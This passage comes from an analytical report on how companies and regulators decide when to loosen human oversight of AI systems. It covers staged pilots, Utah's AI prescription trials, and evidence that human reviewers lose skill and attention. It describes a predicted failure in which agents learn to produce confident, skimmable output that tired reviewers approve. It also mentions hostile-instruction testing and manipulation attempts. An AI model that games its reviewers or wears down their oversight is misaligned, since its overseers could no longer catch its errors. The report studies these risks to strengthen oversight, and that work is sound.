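| 1. Proof of concept | Run approved templates outside live systems | Valid searches, blocked unsafe searches, and resistance to hostile instructions | Whether to start a pilot |
| 2. Shadow-mode pilot | Search limited live data while analysts oversee it | Staff training, complete logs, usefulness, false positives and cost | Whether to release it or restrict its uses |
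| 3. Controlled production | Run searches for approved analysts within a budget | Reliability, cost, attempts to bypass the rules, and contribution to real incidents | Whether to expand, continue or roll back |
| 4. Agent-assisted engineering | Let coding agents propose changes to templates and tests | Test results, reviewers' acceptance and readiness to undo changes | Whether to allow wider use |

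An engineering review board decides whether to promote an agent to the next mode. An executive sponsor, such as the head of information security, approves live use, while the manager of the security team sets the criteria for a successful pilot. Stop conditions include missing logs, excessive access rights, unstable costs and no way to roll back. If an agent attempts a prohibited action, it loses access to the tool.

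These conditions are specific enough for a board to apply, but most of the numerical targets belong to the offline tests. Those tests require at least 95% of searches to match the structure of the data, and they require the broker to block every unsafe request that testers plant. Meeting the second target is weaker evidence when testers plant few requests. If they plant 50 and the broker blocks them all, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar requests. For the later stages, managers must decide for themselves how many false positives are acceptable.

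Analysts see and use the AI's results in the stage 2 pilot, so it isn't strictly shadow mode. One measure is how often they accept the AI's suggested next steps, which has the same weakness as any agreement rate. A company could fix this by first having some analysts investigate the same cases without the AI. De La Cruz and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for future studies, with matched tasks in a varied order.

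The scheme never reaches the exception-handling mode. Searches can read data but not change it, and the developers leave actions such as disconnecting a computer to separate rules. They present a design and a plan for evaluating it, but don't claim the design has improved security in a working team.

### Promotion and demotion in self-driving laboratories

*Safe-SDL* (2026) gives simpler rules for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its levels run from 0, where AI only advises, to 5 (full autonomy), which the paper describes as not currently achievable. A person approves each step at level 1 and continuously monitors the system at level 2. At level 3, the system works alone within strict limits while a person stands by, and at level 4 people check it periodically.

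To move from level 2 to level 3, a system needs an incident-free record, typically of hundreds of successful operations. A safety incident or a breach of its limits automatically moves it to a lower level. It can't advance again until people have found the root cause and verified a fix.

Automatic demotion is the best feature of this scheme, because nobody has to argue for caution while a deadline approaches. The requirement for promotion is weaker, because a clean run of 300 operations rules out only incident rates above 1%. A laboratory that runs 50 operations a day could still have an incident every two days, which might be tolerable if the incidents are spilled samples but not if they are explosions.

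*Safe-SDL* relies on more than the record. In one of its cases, an AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would jump to 300°C, so the safety software rejected the command and the planner switched to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A laboratory would need to decide in advance whether such a near miss interrupts a clean record. It probably should, at least when the aim is to estimate how often the planner proposes something dangerous.

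A clean record can also contain errors that the instruments and people monitoring the system failed to detect. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument couldn't tell them apart, so the system treated the step as a success and carried on, and the final result was a useless mixture.

Demotion after a single incident wouldn't work for the invoice company's ordinary errors, since some happen every day. The company needs one trigger for serious events and another for a rise in the error rate. The table of gates sets the limit at 20 errors in 2,000 audited invoices. At that limit, a system whose usual error rate is 0.63% would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of audits. If its error rate doubled, an audit would detect the increase about 87% of the time.

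The company also needs a plan for returning the system to closer oversight. Exception handling takes seven clerks and full oversight takes 63, so the company couldn't return every invoice to full oversight overnight. It could return only the affected class of invoices, delay payments that aren't urgent, or keep trained staff in other departments to call on. Without such a plan, managers will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

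### Utah's two prescription pilots

Utah has set gates for AI in medicine, where errors can injure people. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. An earlier pilot with Doctronic covers prescription renewals. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

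| | Acne prescriptions (Nolla Health) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | New prescriptions for a few skin treatments | Renewals of about 190 common drugs |
| A physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A physician reviews afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
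| Upper bound after a clean first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
| Upper bound after two clean stages | 0.6% | 0.24% |

In both pilots, the first stage is full oversight. The second is a slow form of monitored operation, because a physician can correct a mistake only after the prescription has gone out. The third is close to exception handling with an audit sample.

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 acne patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 300 of the next 10,000 patients would get a wrong prescription. The 3% limit assumes that physicians catch every error. If they caught only half, the limit would be about 6%.

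This may still be a defensible gate for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation or delay and the patient can stop the treatment. The main danger is unusual cases. For instance, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and the first 100 patients may include very few pregnant women. The company should deliberately test such cases before the first stage ends.

The weekly sample will add evidence slowly. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week (an invented figure), reaching 3,000 would take almost three years, and the pilot lasts only one year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does stop Nolla from loosening the protocol alone, since all parties, including the state's licensing division, must sign any amendment.

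The renewal pilot requires more cases but covers more dangerous drugs, including blood thinners. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians would review an average of 1.3 patients per drug in the first stage. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the first-stage requirement as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 reviews and much better evidence about each class. But the agreement itself refers to the first 250 patients.

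Doctronic's plan also defines its stages by number of patients rather than by results. It measures how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. The physicians review decisions the AI has already made, so agreement may overstate its accuracy. The company's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so that result can't replace any of the 250 reviews.

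The state can end the renewal agreement at any time and for any reason, which is a strong but blunt safeguard. A rule that automatically restored physician approval after a serious error would be easier to use.

The renewal pilot was still in its first stage about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The office said it needed more time to draw firm conclusions.

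Doctors disagree about whether the safeguards are enough. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Cabrera, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, 2026) in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers the safeguards meaningful (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The staged review gives the first patients real protection, but it is much less useful as proof that later patients will be safe without it.

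### What happens when nobody sets a gate

Many people loosen oversight without formal evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two consecutive user messages. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so people seem to move from something like full oversight to monitored operation as they gain experience. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. This growth was fairly steady across model releases, so it probably reflected users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks as well as better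 models.

This is better than users no longer paying attention, but the study doesn't show that they interrupted at the right moments. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, leaving the more trusting ones in the experienced group. A programmer's confidence comes from their own past tasks, which may not include a dangerous one. For example, fifty good sessions of editing web pages are poor evidence that the agent can safely change a live database.

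Many of the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed also expected their organisations to loosen oversight gradually. The car-software architect expected AI to take over much of the routine checking too, while people concentrated on deciding what the product should do. Eighteen interviews can't show how common these expectations are. Few of the practitioners described a numerical threshold for loosening oversight, and even Malik's readiness indicators for cloud networks include no numbers for the step at which engineers stop approving repairs.

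The undersea-vehicle consultant who hoped to release the human step by step also described a team that skipped a step. Its engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. When they did test it, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off had to stop it.

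## Checking that operators can still catch errors

An evidence gate can show that operators catch errors well at the time a company adopts a mode, but a year later the same people may have become worse at it, because the mode changes what they practise and pay attention to. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The operator then has to watch a system that the company installed because it does the job better than a person, and take over when it fails.

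### How each mode fails

Under full oversight, the usual failure is that operators approve cases out of habit. A clerk who checks 160 invoices a day will see about three errors, so "approve" is nearly always right and easy to choose without thinking. Similarly, Bainbridge notes that a classic way to keep plant operators attentive was to make them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Selective approval has the same weakness in the cases that need approval.

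Operators' attention lapses in monitored operation. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

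Results from partly automated driving are less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload in drivers, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

Under exception handling, operators lose context and skill. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but after months of watching, they may make it swing above and below the target, as an inexperienced operator does. They also usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely.

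Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never learn those skills. The invoice company could have the same problem. Its first seven exception clerks may have processed invoices for years, so their early results could make the mode look safer than it will be once newcomers replace them.

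### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while the automation works, but to make people perform worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The idea is based on a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the degrees and the results within each experiment, then calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

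| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The result for workload could be due to chance. The correlation for performance after a failure was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. That figure seems to come from only two experiments, but if it holds up, it is a good reason to let the invoice clerks see the system's analysis but make the decision themselves.

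Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, such as pilots or air traffic controllers. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none of the three found that automation affected it.

Their own evidence comes from nuclear control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four simulator studies:

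- In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped when something failed. Researchers examined 17 probable cases in which operators had lost touch with the plant, but the expected decline in performance was absent.
- In a 1998 study, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. When the researchers tried to confirm the levels from records of what the automation did, they could justify almost any classification.
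- In a first experiment on automated procedures, automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers working alone.
- In a second experiment on procedures, situation awareness rose with automation, although operators reported more of the difficulties that come with being out of the loop.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with licensed crews following procedures in a full nuclear simulator. The crews' situation awareness increased with automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure didn't appear.

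Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test. The failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close, while the software that helped the crews kept working. One would expect good software to help people deal with a broken valve. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. Its test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, and a crew can know that without knowing the current readings.

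The first objection matters most for AI oversight, because an invoice clerk has to notice when the system is wrong. The nuclear studies give good reason not to assume that trained professionals will do as badly as students, but they don't show that professionals would catch the automation's own mistakes. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), another study of a complex control setting, also favours automation. It found that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between participants at the highest level. It adds that a middle level could provide much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost. Because the evidence is divided, a company has to test its own operators.

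### Consent compared with exception

In one simulator experiment, pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background operated an unmanned aircraft under management by consent or management by exception. The researchers found no significant differences between the two arrangements in performance, workload or situation awareness. The arrangements may still differ in safety, because an experiment can easily miss a difference in rare errors.

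Another experiment suggests what such errors might look like. Each participant directed four simulated drones with one of four levels of decision support. Management by exception, the highest level, gave the best results on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy friendly targets more often. A company that compared only average scores would have chosen the mode with the most of these catastrophic errors.

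Timing an intervention is also difficult. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers incidents from an imagined future system where aircraft choose more of their own routes and the controller handles exceptions. Controllers were tempted to intervene early, but this was hard to justify because it would reduce traffic, and hard to do because of their workload. Intervening late was just as difficult. An invoice clerk who can pause all payments has a milder version of this problem, since a false alarm delays payments to thousands of suppliers. Managers can help by saying in advance that they will accept some unnecessary pauses.

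### Experiments with people who review AI output

Medical experiments show that a wrong suggestion can mislead a reviewer. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with ratings that they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the rating was right | Correct when the rating was wrong |
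|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI was wrong, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of those cases wrong. A company that tested its reviewers only on cases where the AI was right would see little difference between experience levels.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had taken such training worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The half whose advice had errors planted in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice. The trial was small and used written cases, but it closely resembles full oversight because the physicians were free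 to reject the advice.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel that could become cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of such growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

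The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's markings and searched less carefully without them. But this observational study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including 734 with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. The study is a good reason to measure unaided skill regularly, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose after three months of using AI. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and later test all of them without it.

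### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on. They summarise the claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. An overseer needs to know the task, follow what the agent is doing and question its decisions.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent that does most of the work leaves fewer chances to do so.
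3. The job also gets harder. Users have to pursue their own goals, answer requests for permission and follow long records of actions, which agents produce faster than anyone can properly review.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The second step has some support from older work on automation and from recent studies of AI use. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The fourth step is a prediction. It is plausible because people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues call the loop only a potential one.

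One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons why adapting may be harder, but not reasons to think people will fail to do it. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupt it more often, which suggests that some people do adapt, at least among those who keep using it.

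Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs help, but point out that explanations can increase unjustified trust and do nothing about fatigue after hours of approvals. The experiments on explanations support this caution.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on AI comes from users' own accounts and from studies of people who use AI to write, learn or solve problems. For example, it cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. Overseeing AI may affect people differently from using it. The paper makes a good case that companies should check for declining oversight, but it doesn't establish how fast the decline happens or whether it happens to most overseers.

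The proposed remedies are of six types. The examples in the table apply them to the invoice company.

| Type of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | A clerk records a decision before seeing the system's answer |
| Decision design | The system groups related payments so that a clerk can judge them together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers plant known errors and track review times |
| Training | Clerks regularly process invoices without AI |
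| Scheduling | Clerks take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers have no targets for the number of approvals |

Mitchell and colleagues took most of these measures from earlier research on automation, medicine and human-computer interaction, but they mark two as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other checks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. The researchers report no test of the whole set on people who oversee agents, and they ask others to evaluate such measures. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so staff may resist the remedies that work best.

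Breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits seem the best place to start because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, they work even if the overseer's judgement has already declined. A prompt asking a tired clerk to think harder works only if the clerk is still able to.

### Inserting known errors

An inserted-error test measures how many mistakes operators catch. The company adds invoices with known errors to the normal work, makes them look like any others, and counts how many the clerks reject. Airports have long done something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

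Suppose clerks catch 40 of 50 inserted errors, or 80%. Because 50 is a small sample, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. More errors give a more precise estimate:

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If the clerks caught 35 of 50 in the next quarter, the fall could easily be chance, but a fall to 30 probably wouldn't be.

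The inserted errors have to be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A clerk who suddenly sees ten errors in a morning will become more alert and catch a larger share than on a normal day. If the company spreads 50 errors over a week and 63 clerks, the error rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. But each clerk then sees fewer than one inserted error on average, so the test measures the group as a whole. Testing one clerk with 50 errors, at one a week, would take nearly a year.

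The planted errors should also resemble the errors the system makes. A misspelt company name is easy to plant and easy to spot, while a duplicate invoice with a new number is harder to catch. The company can copy errors that audits have found and report the catch rate for each type. It should also count the correct invoices that clerks reject, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

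Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The risk is serious if clerks believe the planted errors are the system's own. The company can reduce it by telling clerks that tests take place, without saying when, and by revealing each planted error afterwards. Software must block payment of every planted invoice, whatever the clerk decides. Operators of dangerous equipment should be tested in a simulator.

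Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. If clerks lose pay for failing tests, they will have a reason to warn one another about the tests, and the results will become less useful.

### Second reviews, takeover drills and override rates

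An independent second review measures detection of real errors. Another clerk checks the same invoices without seeing the first clerk's decisions. Suppose that, in a batch of 2,000 invoices, the first clerk finds 32 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first clerk therefore caught 24 of the second clerk's 30 errors, or 80%. If the two clerks' chances of finding an error are independent, the company can also estimate the total:

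total errors ≈ 32 × 30 ÷ 24 = 40

Together the clerks found 38 different errors, so about two remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If ten more invoices were for goods that never arrived, and neither clerk could see the delivery records, the batch would contain 50 errors and the first clerk's true catch rate would be 64%. Inserted errors can reveal a type of error that both clerks miss, as long as someone thinks to include that type.

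A takeover drill tests whether people can do the work when the system stops. The invoice company could switch the system off for one class of invoices on an ordinary afternoon and measure how long the clerks take to understand what is outstanding, how many invoices they process each hour, and how many they get wrong. To tell whether skill has declined, it needs the same figures from before it introduced the system. Even at three minutes per invoice, seven clerks could process only about 1,120 of a day's 10,000 invoices, so the drill should also test whether they choose the urgent ones.

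Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the practice should teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as fixed responses. If a failure develops within seconds, practice won't help, and the system needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice from normal work.

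Override rates, which measure how often operators reject or change the system's decision, are easier to collect. They have the same weakness as agreement rates, because a falling override rate may mean that the system makes fewer errors or that clerks catch fewer. Testing clerks with inserted errors can distinguish the two. If they still catch 80% of the inserted errors, the system has probably improved.

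Review times provide another clue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern may mean that attention is declining, though clerks also get faster as they learn. A company should treat them as a reason to run an inserted-error test, not as proof that someone has stopped reading.

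### Combining coverage, detection and remediation

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for organisations that have no other way to quantify supervision:

coverage × detection × remediation

They don't define the terms, but a natural reading is that coverage is the share of errors that reach a person, detection is the share of those that the person notices, and remediation is the share of those that someone corrects in time. The product is then the share of all errors that people correct. The table is based on the earlier invoice figures and the assumption that clerks correct every error they catch in the first two modes. The figures for monitored operation are invented.

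| Mode | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Share corrected | Errors left each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full oversight | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Exception handling only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 74 |
| Monitored operation | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 157 |

Each factor needs a different check. The company can estimate coverage from an audit sample, detection from inserted errors and second reviews, and remediation from payment records and drills. It has to measure coverage as the share of errors that clerks see, not the share of invoices. Under exception handling, clerks see only 5% of invoices, but these contain 70% of the errors, so using 5% as coverage would give a result of 0.045 and make the mode look useless.

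Under exception handling, improving the detector moderately would help more than training the clerks further. Even perfect clerks could raise the measure only from 0.63 to 0.70, because 30% of errors never reach them. If the system flagged 80% of its errors and the clerks performed the same, the measure would be 0.72.

Like an average cost, the measure can hide rare catastrophes, so the company should calculate it separately for its most dangerous errors.

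### When referrals fall

The measure shows how much it matters why referrals fell. Suppose the invoice company's queue shrinks from 500 referrals a day to 300, of which 84 contain errors. The cause could be either a better system or a worse detector.

| | Before | Better system | Worse detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices referred each day | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Errors among them | 140 | 84 | 84 |
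| Unflagged errors | 60 | 36 | 116 |
| All errors | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Share corrected, if clerks catch 90% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Errors expected in 2,000 audited unflagged invoices | 13 | 7 | 24 |

Clerks would see the same queue in both cases, with errors in 28% of referrals. They could be as careful as ever, and the difference would show up only in the audit sample.

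Prove AI lists ordinary business changes that can make a detector less accurate even when no one has changed the detector itself. An acquisition may bring in companies with different habits, a new payment system may fill in a reference field differently, or a new product may create a type of transaction that no rule covers. Managers can therefore track how the mix of invoices changes over time to see when the old referral rules may no longer work.

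Outside auditors who sample only the referred cases can make the same mistake as managers. Those cases usually look orderly because each has a name, a time and a written reason. Prove AI points out that they are also the least representative part of the work.
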